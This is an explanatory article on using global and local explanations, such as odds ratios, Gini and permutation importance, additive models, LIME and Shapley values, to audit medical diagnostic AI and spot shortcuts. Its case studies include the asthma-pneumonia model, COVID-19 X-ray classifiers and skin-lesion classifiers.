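# Using explanations to audit AI diagnostic decisions and judge confidence in individual cases

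## What explanations of a diagnostic AI are for

AI diagnostic support is software that uses a trained model to suggest a diagnosis or estimate disease risk for a clinician, who makes the decision. The model learns patterns from the records or images of earlier patients, and many such models are too complex for anyone to tell from their structure how they reach a result. Developers therefore often add explanations, such as a ranking of the factors that count most across all patients or a coloured overlay on one patient's scan. Regulators, hospitals and clinicians use these explanations to check a model against medical knowledge, decide how far to trust a single result, and find out what went wrong after an error.

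A family doctor might open a patient's record and see "high risk of heart attack, 97%". She still has to decide whether to refer him, order tests and start treatment, or whether her own examination gives no reason to. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports on an expert group that the UK's medical-device regulator, the MHRA, convened to look at results of this kind. The group saw two "high risk" results from the same neural network, a model built from layers of connected units whose workings are hard to read. Both results carried 97%, and one of them was wrong. The explanation for the wrong one listed old age, an irregular heartbeat and other factors that the group accepted as clinically valid.

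People want explanations to answer three different questions about such a result. A regulator, or a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, asks whether the model is fit for use. A clinical reviewer asks whether it relies on factors that medicine connects with the disease. The treating clinician asks whether this result is right for this patient. An answer to one question can be useless for another. The network above relied on sound risk factors and was still wrong about one patient. A model is also sometimes right about the current patient for a reason that will fail on later patients, and the hospital then has a problem that the treating clinician has no reason to notice.

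### Kinds of explanation

A global explanation describes what a model relies on across all patients, while a local explanation describes what produced its result for one patient. Alattal and colleagues point out that doctors already explain in both ways when they describe how a disease generally works and then justify a diagnosis from one person's symptoms, tests and history.

Explaining individual decisions and explaining how a program works in general also have different effects. In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, Alam and Mueller (2021) had eighty undergraduates play patients of a simulated diagnostic program. The program first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, the most likely condition given the symptoms, then changed the diagnosis to coeliac disease some weeks later. Students who received reasons for each decision were more satisfied around the change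 of diagnosis than those who received none. An initial tutorial on how the program worked in general had no effect on satisfaction at the time, but it improved students' later ratings of how well they understood the program. Students in a simulation are weak evidence about clinicians, and satisfaction does not measure accuracy. Still, a developer who supplies only one kind of explanation should not expect it to have the same effects as the other.

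Explanations also differ in where they come from. An interpretable model has a structure that a person can read, so the model is its own explanation. Examples are a short scoring rule (two points for age over 75, three for previous angina, refer at four) and an additive model, which sums a separate contribution from each factor. A model that nobody can read directly is usually called a black box. Developers explain it with a separate post hoc method, which probes the model after training and summarises the findings. The method might, for instance, alter the inputs slightly and record how the output changes. Post hoc methods dominate in radiology because many of the tools used there are black boxes, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026).

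A post hoc explanation can misrepresent the model it describes, so its faithfulness needs to be distinguished from its plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model used. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a clinician, whether or not it is faithful. Durak and colleagues describe X-ray models that learned to recognise a collapsed lung by the drain doctors had already inserted to treat it. An explanation that highlights the drain is faithful but implausible, and it is very useful because it exposes the fault. An explanation that highlights the lung when the model relied on the drain is plausible but unfaithful. Durak and colleagues consider this combination more worrying, because nobody can tell it from a faithful explanation by looking at it.

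### Right and wrong results in 1,000 patients

Whether a model is fit for use depends first on how often it is right. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the model flags, specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag, and precision is the share of flagged patients who are ill. The neural network that Alattal and colleagues showed their experts had a sensitivity of 75%, a specificity of 85% and a precision of 43% on synthetic records modelled on British primary care. These rates are consistent with each other if about 130 in every 1,000 patients are ill, which gives the following counts.

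| | Ill (heart attack) | Healthy (no heart attack) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output "high risk" | 98 | 130 | 228 |
| Model output "low risk" | 32 | 740 | 772 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

The model flags 98 of the 130 ill patients and 130 of the 870 healthy ones, so fewer than half of the flagged patients are ill. This share, the model's precision, depends on how many of the patients tested are ill. At a hospital where only 20 patients in 1,000 were ill, the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would flag 15 ill patients and 147 healthy ones. Its precision would fall to about 9%.

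The 97% on the doctor's screen is the model's output for one patient, and it may or may not match how often the model is right when it outputs 97%.

Explanations do not change the counts in the table. A local explanation is useful to the treating clinician to the extent that it helps her tell the 98 from the 130. The counts come from one set of patients, and a global explanation can help a regulator judge whether they will hold for the next set by showing what the model relies on.

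### Relying on the model too much or too little

A clinician can misuse a good model by following it when it is wrong or ignoring it when it is right. Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, and Durak and colleagues warn that a visually persuasive explanation may strengthen it. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish these two errors, so it helps to measure them separately. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the clinician adopted the AI's advice, out of those where the clinician was initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the clinician kept their own answer, out of those where the clinician was initially right and the AI was wrong.

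Suppose a doctor judges 100 cases alone and then again with the AI's suggestion. She and the AI are both right in 70 cases and both wrong in 5, and her answers to these don't change. In 15 cases she is wrong and the AI is right. She switches to the AI's answer in 9 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 60%. In the other 10 she is right and the AI is wrong. She keeps her answer in 7 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 70%. With the AI's suggestions, she gets 86 cases right, up from 80.

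Suppose that every suggestion now comes with a persuasive explanation, and the doctor accepts 14 of the 15 good corrections but keeps only 2 of her own 10 right answers. Her relative AI reliance rises to 93%, and her relative self-reliance drops to 20%. The number of patients who get a wrong diagnosis that she would have got right alone rises from 3 to 8. The total is still 86, so a study that measured only accuracy would show no effect from the explanations.

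### Explanation, validation or a readable model

Doctors asked for explanations long before neural networks reached the clinic. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians to rate 15 statements about what a computer consultation system should be able to do, from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its decisions on diagnosis and treatment ranked first, at 1.42, while never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45. The sample leaned towards physicians interested in medical computing, since 85 of the 146 had signed up for a Stanford course on the subject and most of those approached outside the course did not reply. Explanations were also easier to provide at the time. As Alam and Mueller note, early expert systems gave explanations as logical rules, closely tied to the knowledge that the systems used to diagnose. Clinicians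 now ask for explanations from models that contain no such rules. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, reviewed 22 studies, all published since 2020, and found that health professionals mostly stress post hoc explanations of the individual case, with heat maps and rankings of factors. Such surveys are good evidence about what clinicians will adopt, but they cannot show that explanations improve a diagnosis.

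Researchers disagree about whether explanations help people audit AI diagnoses and judge how confident to be in individual cases, and about what should follow if they don't. Some consider explanations necessary for safe use. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) base this argument on how AI differs from other medical products. A model may be biased against some groups of patients, become less reliable when the incoming data change, or depend on a correlation unrelated to the disease, and it can spread through a health system very fast. Explanations allow developers to discard a clinically implausible model before anyone pays for a trial, and give users a chance to notice and report faults that the trial missed.

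The opposing camp would rely mainly on validation, meaning tests of the model on patients whose data were not used to train it. The best-known statement of this position is *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021). As Cinà and colleagues summarise its argument, explanations can help people understand a model in general, but they fail in individual cases because users too often cannot decide whether an explanation is sensible and fall back on intuition. McCoy, Brenna and colleagues made the related point that year that medicine already relies on drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, because trials have shown that they work.

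Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection about individual cases applies mainly to images. When a heat map marks a kidney, the radiologist cannot know whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. In a health record, each entry has a plain meaning, so a clinician who reads that body-mass index and glucose drove the result can consider whether that makes medical sense. This is a fair point about meaning, but it doesn't show that the explanation is faithful, since a clinician may understand "glucose" and still not know whether the model used it. The wrong 97% result also came from this sort of data, with factors that everybody understood. Cinà and colleagues also argue that diagnostic AI is better compared to an X-ray machine than to a drug. Hospitals let only trained specialists operate X-ray machines because the machines can fail in ways that somebody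 has to control.

Validation also has limits. A letter to *Nature Medicine*, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), argues that recurring tests at the places that use a model should replace a test on outside data before deployment. Recurring tests make validation a stronger safeguard but also much more expensive. Even then, if the model's validated precision is 43%, the treating clinician has no way to tell which of the 228 flagged patients were flagged correctly.

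Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, rejects the choice between the two camps and recommends building models that people can read when the stakes are high. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, support this position by arguing that if a post hoc explanation matched the black box completely, people could read the explanation, and the model would no longer be a black box. So any explanation that a black box still needs must be unfaithful, or at least of unknown faithfulness. This argument proves somewhat less than it seems to, because an incomplete explanation can be true in what it covers. For example, it is useful to know that the output drops when the drain is hidden, even though this leaves out nearly everything about the model.

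Interpretable models may often involve no loss of accuracy, although that is the usual objection to them. In the heart-attack data of Alattal and colleagues, a logistic regression, whose weights anyone can inspect, reached a sensitivity of 78% against the neural network's 75%, at the same specificity. However, the models used 22 variables from health records, which suit an interpretable model. X-rays are not already divided into variables, so the result may not carry over to them. Where an interpretable model is less accurate, Babic and colleagues, whose 2021 article in *Science* was reported by HealthExec, would sometimes accept the loss for the sake of fair procedure.

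The dispute has narrowed since 2021. Cinà and colleagues now say that thorough validation should be the default, that simple, readable models should take priority wherever possible, and that explanation techniques may not yet be mature enough for guidelines to require them. Afroogh and colleagues, who include Ghassemi, want qualified experts to check predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, instead of post hoc explanations meant to gain users' trust. But they exempt interpretable models from their criticism and accept that explanation tools help developers find faults. Most of the remaining disagreement is about local post hoc explanations shown to the treating clinician.

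Reviewers writing in 2026 have not settled what explanations of a diagnostic AI are for. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, from April, concludes that many post hoc techniques risk adding a layer of uncertainty. *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, from September, still calls explainability a clinical and ethical imperative. It relies on a clinician to contain the harm from misleading explanations, although the explanations were supposed to help that clinician catch the model's mistakes. Durak and colleagues prefer an interpretable model where its performance is comparable, and keep post hoc methods for auditing the black-box models that hospitals already use. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in an editorial in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, focus instead on what an explanation must enable people to understand and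 do, because a persuasive explanation may be little evidence that the prediction is dependable.

The argument has lasted partly because few measurements exist. Durak and colleagues cite a systematic review of 490 radiology studies that used deep learning, published between January 2016 and January 2021. Of these, 179 included some form of explanation, and one formally measured the quality of the explanation.

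## Finding what a model relies on and checking it against clinical knowledge

To audit what a diagnostic model relies on, a hospital or regulator can first choose a global method that suits the model and use it to list the factors or image features that most influence the output. Clinicians then sort these into expected, unexpected but possible, and wrong. Finally, the auditors test the suspect items by changing one at a time, leaving the rest of the record or image alone, and recording how much the output changes.

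The sorting measures clinical-knowledge conformity, the agreement between what a model relies on and medical knowledge of the disease. Its main purpose is to catch shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but aren't signs of the disease, like the drain in the X-rays of collapsed lungs. The experiment guards against errors in the list, since every global method misranks features under some conditions.

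### Four ways to list what a model relies on

For models that work on patient records, the oldest list is the table of odds ratios that comes with a logistic regression. The model adds up weighted factors to get the log odds of disease:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of disease, p / (1 − p) is the odds, x₁ and x₂ are the patient's factors, and each β is a weight. A factor's odds ratio, e^β, is the number that multiplies the odds when the factor rises by one unit and the others stay the same. A value above 1 means the factor raises the risk. An odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds but not the risk. It takes a patient from 10% to 18%, because odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 9, and takes a patient at 50% to 67%. The odds ratio also depends on the factor's unit. An odds ratio of 1.05 per year of age is the same as 1.63 per decade, so a reviewer who ranks factors by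 odds ratio may put age near the bottom only because it is measured in years. When two factors overlap, the weight of each also depends on whether the other is in the model.

A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which splits the patients repeatedly with questions such as "is the heart rate above 110?", so it has no weights to read. Analysts usually rank its factors by their mean decrease in Gini impurity. If p is the share of a group who are ill, the group's impurity is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for an even mix and 0 when everyone has the same diagnosis. Suppose 50 of 100 patients are ill. Splitting them by chest pain gives 60 patients with pain, of whom 45 are ill, and 40 without, of whom 5 are ill. The two groups have impurities of 0.375 and 0.219, which average 0.31 when weighted by group size, so the split lowers impurity from 0.5 by 0.19. A factor's score is the sum of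 these reductions over all the splits that use it, averaged over the trees.

This score is biased towards factors with many values. Chest pain allows one split, while a blood test with 80 distinct readings allows 79, and the best of those 79 may separate the training patients fairly well by chance. Auditors can check for this by adding a column of random numbers to the data, retraining the model, and discounting any factor that ranks below the random column.

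Permutation importance works for any model. The auditor measures the model's performance on patients not used in training, shuffles one factor's values among those patients, and measures again. The drop in performance, usually averaged over several shuffles, is that factor's importance. A common measure of performance is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If shuffling blood pressure lowers the AUC from 0.85 to 0.80, the importance of blood pressure is 0.05.

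The drop in AUC after shuffling a factor can be misleading when factors are correlated. Creatinine and urea both rise when the kidneys fail. If the auditor shuffles creatinine, the model still has urea, and the AUC hardly moves. The same happens when the auditor shuffles urea, so both rank near the bottom even if the model relies heavily on kidney function. Shuffling also creates patients who cannot exist, such as pregnant 85-year-olds, and part of the drop may come from the model's behaviour on them. Shuffling correlated factors together solves the first problem and reduces the second.

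Gini and permutation importance also have a weakness for clinical review: neither shows whether a factor raises or lowers the predicted risk. A clinician who sees asthma high on a list of factors for pneumonia risk will probably mark it as an expected factor, even if asthma lowers the risk in the model.

An additive model does show direction, and it shows it for every value of a factor. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe a version with this form:

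log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

A reviewer sees each one-factor f as a curve and each two-factor f as a coloured grid. The data determine the shape of each curve, whereas in logistic regression every curve is a straight line. The height of a curve is a contribution to the log odds, so a rise of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In Caruana and colleagues' model of death from pneumonia, the age curve is at −0.27 for patients under 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches 0.35 at 86. On this curve alone, an 86-year-old's odds of death are therefore almost twice a 40-year-old's. Caruana and colleagues also centre each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero, which lets a reviewer delete a curve without shifting the average prediction.

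Reading the curves also reveals faults in the data. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and Caruana and colleagues found that no patient had a recorded value in that range. Somebody had apparently treated those rates as normal and entered them as zero, which was the value for 91% of patients. The curve for urea showed a lower risk at zero, which meant that urea was not measured or was assumed to be normal. Doctors probably don't order the test for patients who look well, so the model was partly relying on the doctors' judgement.

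The curves still show correlations. If a developer adds or removes a factor and retrains the model, the curves of related factors change. A model can also have too many terms for anyone to review carefully. Caruana and colleagues built a second model that predicts readmission to hospital within 30 days from 3,956 factors, and it had more than 4,000 terms. They suggest sorting the terms by importance and reviewing the most important first, but found that no single measure of importance was best for this.

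### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

The pneumonia model has its origins in a large American project in the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would use the predictions to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also tried a method that learns readable rules, and one rule it learned was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

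In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a talk, Caruana recalls that the team took the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they said the rule probably reflected a true pattern in the data. Patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. If a hospital used a model with this pattern to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would miss the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

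The team assumed that the neural networks had learned that asthma lowers risk, since they had trained on the same data. It could have removed asthma from the data or retrained without the asthma patients, but according to Caruana and colleagues, it rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

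Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained additive models on one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 factors. About 11% of the patients had died. On the 4,352 patients held back for testing, the additive model with pairs of factors reached an AUC of 0.858, against 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. These differences are small and come from a single split of the data, but they give no sign that making the model readable worsened its performance. Asthma again appeared protective in the model, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause as for asthma and would investigate before changing those two terms.

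They describe two ways to repair the asthma term. One is to delete it, so that asthma has no direct effect on the prediction, and the other is to redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Redrawing fits medical knowledge better, but somebody has to choose how far to raise the term, which can't be estimated from the data because almost all patients with asthma received the extra care. Retraining the model after deleting the term could partly undo the repair, because the 46 factors include wheezing and chronic lung disease, which could take over some of the effect of asthma.

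Testing on held-back patients would not have exposed the fault, since those patients had received the same care. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that such predictions give the model high accuracy on the test set. A repaired model may well score worse on that test and still be safer for patients. Caruana also notes that the unrepaired model suits a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen to patients under the care they actually get. Clinicians therefore need to know a model's purpose before they can classify an item as wrong.

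### COVID-19 classifiers and the markings on X-rays

An X-ray has no named variables to rank or plot, so auditors need other ways to find out which parts of the image matter to a model. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee did this in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021) for a kind of classifier that many groups had published in the first months of the pandemic. They trained their own neural networks in the same way as the published ones. The developers of those classifiers had typically taken images of COVID-19 patients from one source and images of other patients from another, so any consistent difference between the sources separated the two groups perfectly.

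DeGrave and colleagues trained one network on each of two datasets. The first combined 408 images, mostly of COVID-19 patients, from a public collection of published figures and other online sources, with 112,120 images from a single American hospital. The second, which was meant to be fairer, contained 1,596 images of COVID-19 patients and 96,270 images of others, all from one region and one research team. Each network did very well on new images from its own dataset and much worse on images from the other. One network's AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70, and the other's from 0.992 to 0.76. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so each network lost about half or more of its advantage over guessing.

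Such a drop can have innocent causes, and DeGrave and colleagues tested several. Performance also dropped with simpler models, which might have been less prone to pick up irrelevant detail. X-rays in published figures might show more obvious disease than ordinary ones, but the drop remained when they counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen evidence of COVID-19 in it.

DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the shortcuts using heat maps, which colour the regions that most influence one result. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they often marked the letters that label the patient's left or right side, as well as the image edges and the diaphragm, which radiologists don't normally use to look for COVID-19. The researchers also trained generative networks to turn an X-ray of a patient without COVID-19 into one that looked positive, and the reverse. These networks changed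 the density of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed side markers and altered the image borders. Positioning also differed in the second dataset, where 58% of the COVID-19 images were front-to-back views, compared with 5% of the others. Hospitals often use that view for patients who are too ill to stand.

The experiment with the side markers illustrates the fourth step of an audit. DeGrave and colleagues exchanged the markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's log odds for the positive image fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is a fall in odds from about 22,000 to 1 to about 79 to 1. This change was significantly larger than the change from exchanging random patches of the same size. The network would still have classified the image as positive, with a probability of almost 99%, so the marker was a strong influence but not the only one.

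Validation may not be able to replace explanation because, as DeGrave and colleagues point out, some shortcuts work at more than one hospital. If men are more likely than women to have COVID-19 in both datasets, a network that can recognise a patient's sex from the X-ray can use it to keep its score on outside data, without any evidence from the lungs. Even the AUC of 0.70 may therefore overstate how well the network detects the disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their results only partly support this, because the outside test alone was enough to reject these networks. The explanations were necessary to find out what had gone wrong, and they would have been the only warning if the shortcuts had worked everywhere.

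### Skin-lesion classifiers and altered photographs

A heat map can show that a model relies on a letter in the corner of an image, but it is much less useful when the model relies on a colour tint across the whole image. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues therefore used altered images to audit five skin-lesion classifiers in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023). The classifiers had to tell melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless lesions that look like it. Two were publicly available smartphone apps. The others were a reproduction of a famous academic model, an early version of a model later approved in Europe, and a smaller copy of a competition winner.

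For each classifier, DeGrave and colleagues trained generative models to redraw a photograph of a lesion in two versions, one that the classifier rated benign and one that it rated malignant. They designed the training so that the generative model would change a feature only if the change moved the classifier's output in the intended direction. Two dermatologists then compared the versions side by side, without knowing how each had been rated or by which classifier. They chose the version that looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words. After the first 100 pairs, the team grouped these descriptions into a list that the dermatologists could pick from or add to.

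The audit covered 192 lesions for each of the five classifiers, or 960 pairs. Each dermatologist needed about half an hour per set of 20 pairs, or roughly 24 hours in total. The audit also needed ten generative models, each of which took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card. This much labor and computing is a lot for a hospital, but not for a company that wants to sell a diagnostic device.

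Darker pigment in the lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier. It normally pushed the output towards melanoma, as it would a dermatologist's opinion. Some classifiers also responded to irregular pigment networks or to a bluish-white veil over the lesion, both of which dermatologists look for. But features outside the lesion also changed the results, including hair, skin texture, brown spots on the nearby skin and a pinker image. Several of these pushed different classifiers in opposite directions.

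DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of the pink tint by shifting the colours of 20,260 images, since software can change an image's colour without changing anything else. Making the images pinker lowered the academic model's melanoma score and raised one app's score, which matched what the dermatologists had seen. The largest average change was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to move many lesions across a decision threshold. A different lamp or camera setting could have a similar effect. No reliable tool existed for changing most of the other features in isolation, so the evidence for them comes from the altered images and the judgement of two dermatologists.

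Darker surrounding skin shifted all five classifiers' predictions towards melanoma. The effect was strongest in the competition model, which had been trained only on images of light skin. The altered images could not separate skin colour from lighting, but either cause would be a problem for patients with dark skin. The audit found this effect without anyone looking for it, though an auditor working from a list of suspected biases might have checked for it anyway.

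### Conformity and accuracy

One of the smartphone apps agreed best with the dermatologists on which version of an image looked malignant, but it was not the most accurate of the five classifiers. The competition model did better on ordinary photographs, although its developers had trained it only on images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for the skin. None of the five reached satisfactory accuracy on 282 photographs from Stanford's clinics that were not in any classifier's training data.

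A model can use all the right features but combine them badly, or use them well on average but fail for one patient, as the heart-attack network did when its 97% prediction was wrong. Conformity with clinical knowledge rules out some reasons for failure, but the clinicians who check for it don't see how often the model is right.

Clinicians' approval can also distort the audit. *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan, 2020) recommends that experts rate explanation methods, but warns that they may favour methods that match their expectations over methods that show what the model does. If a team tries three global methods and keeps the one whose list the doctors like best, it has chosen the most plausible list, which may not be the most accurate. It would be safer to choose the method before anyone sees a list, or to show the doctors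 all three lists.

Disagreement with clinical knowledge is more informative. One of the five skin classifiers tended to treat darker pigment in dermatoscope images as a sign of a harmless lesion, and its predictions about which version of an image looked malignant contradicted the dermatologists' judgments. It had never been trained on such images and was the least accurate of the five on them. A reviewer could have seen from the pigment finding that something was wrong, even without test results.

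### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A list of important features helps a reviewer find a shortcut only if the shortcut appears on it in a recognisable form. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested this by planting artefacts in training images, so that they knew which shortcut each model used. Post hoc explanations often failed to reveal the shortcut to someone who did not already suspect it, especially when the artefact was hard to see, such as a slight blur. The audits of X-rays and skin lesions were partly protected because they used generative models as well as heat maps. However, as DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge, the dermatologists in the skin-lesion audit could still report only what they noticed and could put into words.

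Auditors can get around this problem by checking the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors, which are models that each respond to one shortcut, such as the sharpness of the image. The researchers tested how well a detector could tell COVID-19 X-rays from the others in a dataset. If its AUC differs clearly from 0.5, the shortcut is present, and any model that trains on the dataset could use it. They found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available dataset that computer scientists had put together, but none in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. A heat map would hardly reveal a difference in sharpness, because sharpness isn't tied to a particular part of the image. Each detector finds only the shortcut it was made for, but an auditor can run a whole set of them before training a diagnostic model.

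*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents another tool for the same stage, AutoQC, a free program for checking large collections of chest X-rays. It produces summary statistics and suggests which images a person should look at. If developers know that two groups of patients differ in positioning or in text on the image, they can balance the groups or use training methods that discourage the model from using the difference.

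Auditors who have access to the model itself, and not only its outputs, can also try to work out what each of its internal units responds to. In principle this could reveal a shortcut that nobody thought to test for, but the units are difficult to interpret. Singh and colleagues cite work showing that you can't establish a unit's importance for a task from either how strongly and selectively it responds or how much it affects the network's decisions. If a unit responds to side markers, auditors have reason to swap some markers and check whether the output changes. Without that experiment, they can't conclude from the unit's response that the diagnosis depends on the markers.

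### Telling a discovery from a shortcut

Medical knowledge is incomplete, so a model may rely on a real signal that clinicians did not expect. Established guidelines for diagnosing melanoma don't mention brown spots near a skin lesion, but DeGrave and colleagues note that these spots can indicate past sun exposure, which is a risk factor. Hair and skin grooves may show where on the body the lesion is. Some of the findings from the three audits can reasonably be sorted as follows, with a test for each.

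| What the model relied on | Sorting | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Fever above 40.5 °C raises the risk of death from pneumonia | Expected | None needed beyond the usual validation |
| The same risk jumps at age 67 | Unexpected but possible | Retrain on another sample of patients |
| Asthma lowers the same risk | Wrong for treatment decisions | Compare patients who received the same care |
| Brown spots near a lesion change the melanoma score | Unexpected but possible | Compare patients with similar sun exposure |
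| A side marker raises the odds of COVID-19 | Wrong | Exchange markers between images |

Data from other hospitals are the natural first test for an item in the middle group. A pattern that comes from one hospital's equipment or habits should disappear at a hospital without them. But a fall in performance elsewhere does not prove that the model used a shortcut. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a study of 5,478 prostate scans from 13 European centres, in which models' AUC fell by 0.05 on average on scans from a different manufacturer or scanning protocol. A drop of that size may occur simply because the same tumour looks different on another machine. The COVID-19 networks' AUC fell more than four times as much. Good performance elsewhere does not prove that a feature is real either, since the asthma pattern would probably reappear at any hospital that sends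 patients with asthma and pneumonia to intensive care.

The auditors can also remove the feature, retrain the model and compare the two versions on outside data. If the new version does as well or better, there is little reason to keep the feature. If it does worse, the feature carried information, and the auditors still have to work out what kind. Correlated features complicate this test, as they do permutation importance. A model retrained without the asthma column can identify many of the same patients from their wheezing, so its score could stay the same even if the original model relied on asthma.

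Results within subgroups come closest to separating the explanations. The auditor holds the suspected cause fixed and checks whether the feature still predicts the disease. If every patient at a hospital has the same side marker, the marker can't distinguish between them, so a classifier that depends on markers should do poorly there. Similarly, asthma should stop looking protective among pneumonia patients who all received ordinary care. The pneumonia project had few patients with asthma who received ordinary care. Such gaps are typical because normal medical practice often prevents the comparison that would settle the question.

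It remains unclear whether the jump at age 67 is real and, if so, what caused it. Caruana and colleagues think it may be real because the estimates around that age are fairly precise. They suggest that retirement may have changed how active people were, what insurance they had and how soon they saw a doctor. In his later slides, Caruana warns that jumps at round numbers are almost always caused by human behaviour or policy. If retirement is the cause, the jump would be a true finding about American patients in the 1990s, and a hospital in another country would have to check whether it held for its own patients before relying on it.

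## Explaining the result for one patient and testing the explanation

Local explanations are meant to show what produced the result for one patient, which a ranking of factors across all patients can't do. Some show which factors moved the output or which part of the image had the most influence. Others show what change would reverse the result or which earlier patients resemble this one. None of them shows that the result is correct. Most are also post hoc, so someone has to test whether they are faithful to the model before a clinician relies on them.

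### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near one patient. The software makes many altered copies of the patient's record, for example with a lower blood pressure or without the angina, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple model to the outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few factors, and gives more weight to copies that are close to the real patient. LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

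Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the original model's output for an altered copy z, g(z) is the simple model's output for the same copy, and π(z) is the weight given to z based on its closeness to the original case. Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the number of factors in g, which keeps the explanation short enough to read.

The doctor sees a bar chart in which, for example, angina and age raise the predicted risk and a normal cholesterol level lowers it. The chart describes the model's behaviour only for patients very similar to hers. Even for them, it may be inaccurate if the simple model fits badly, so the software should display the quality of the fit next to the bars.

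The developer also has to choose how quickly a copy's weight falls with its distance from the real patient. The weight is often set to e^(−d²/σ²), where d is that distance and σ is a width that the developer chooses. At a width of 1, a copy at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02. At a width of 2, the same copy has a weight of 0.37, so copies quite unlike the real patient influence the explanation. Durak and colleagues warn that LIME's results can be sensitive to settings like this. For images, LIME divides the scan into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, hides different combinations of them, and shows the radiologist the patches that mattered most.

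### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among the players according to what each contributed. Here the players are the factors in the patient's record, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this patient and its output when given none of her data. SHAP is the usual software for calculating them.

Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack at 10% when it is given neither her angina nor her age (over 75). The estimate is 40% with angina alone, 20% with age alone, and 70% with both. Each factor's contribution depends on which is added first, so the method averages that contribution over the possible orders.

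| Order | Added by angina | Added by age over 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Angina first | 30 points (10% to 40%) | 30 points (40% to 70%) |
| Age first | 50 points (20% to 70%) | 10 points (10% to 20%) |
| Average (Shapley value) | 40 points | 20 points |

Together the 40 and 20 points make up the whole rise from 10% to 70%. For n factors, the Shapley value of factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · (v(S with i) − v(S))

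The sum runs over every set S of the other factors, |S| is the number of factors in the set, and v(S) is the model's output when only the factors in S are known. The fraction in square brackets is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. The 22 factors in the heart-attack data from the first section give about 4.2 million possible sets of known factors, so software often estimates the values from a sample.

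Most models can't run with a factor missing. To treat age as unknown, the software typically fills in the ages of other patients and averages the outputs, so the result depends on who those patients are. An 80-year-old's age gets a lot of credit if they come from the general population, but hardly any if they come from a geriatric ward. Doctors need to know which patients the software uses for comparison.

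The averages also don't show how factors interact. Angina alone adds 30 points and age alone adds 10, but the two together add 60. The method splits the extra 20 points equally, which gives angina 40 points and age 20. A doctor who subtracts age's 20 points from 70% might conclude that the model would give 50% without the patient's age as an input, when it would give 40%.

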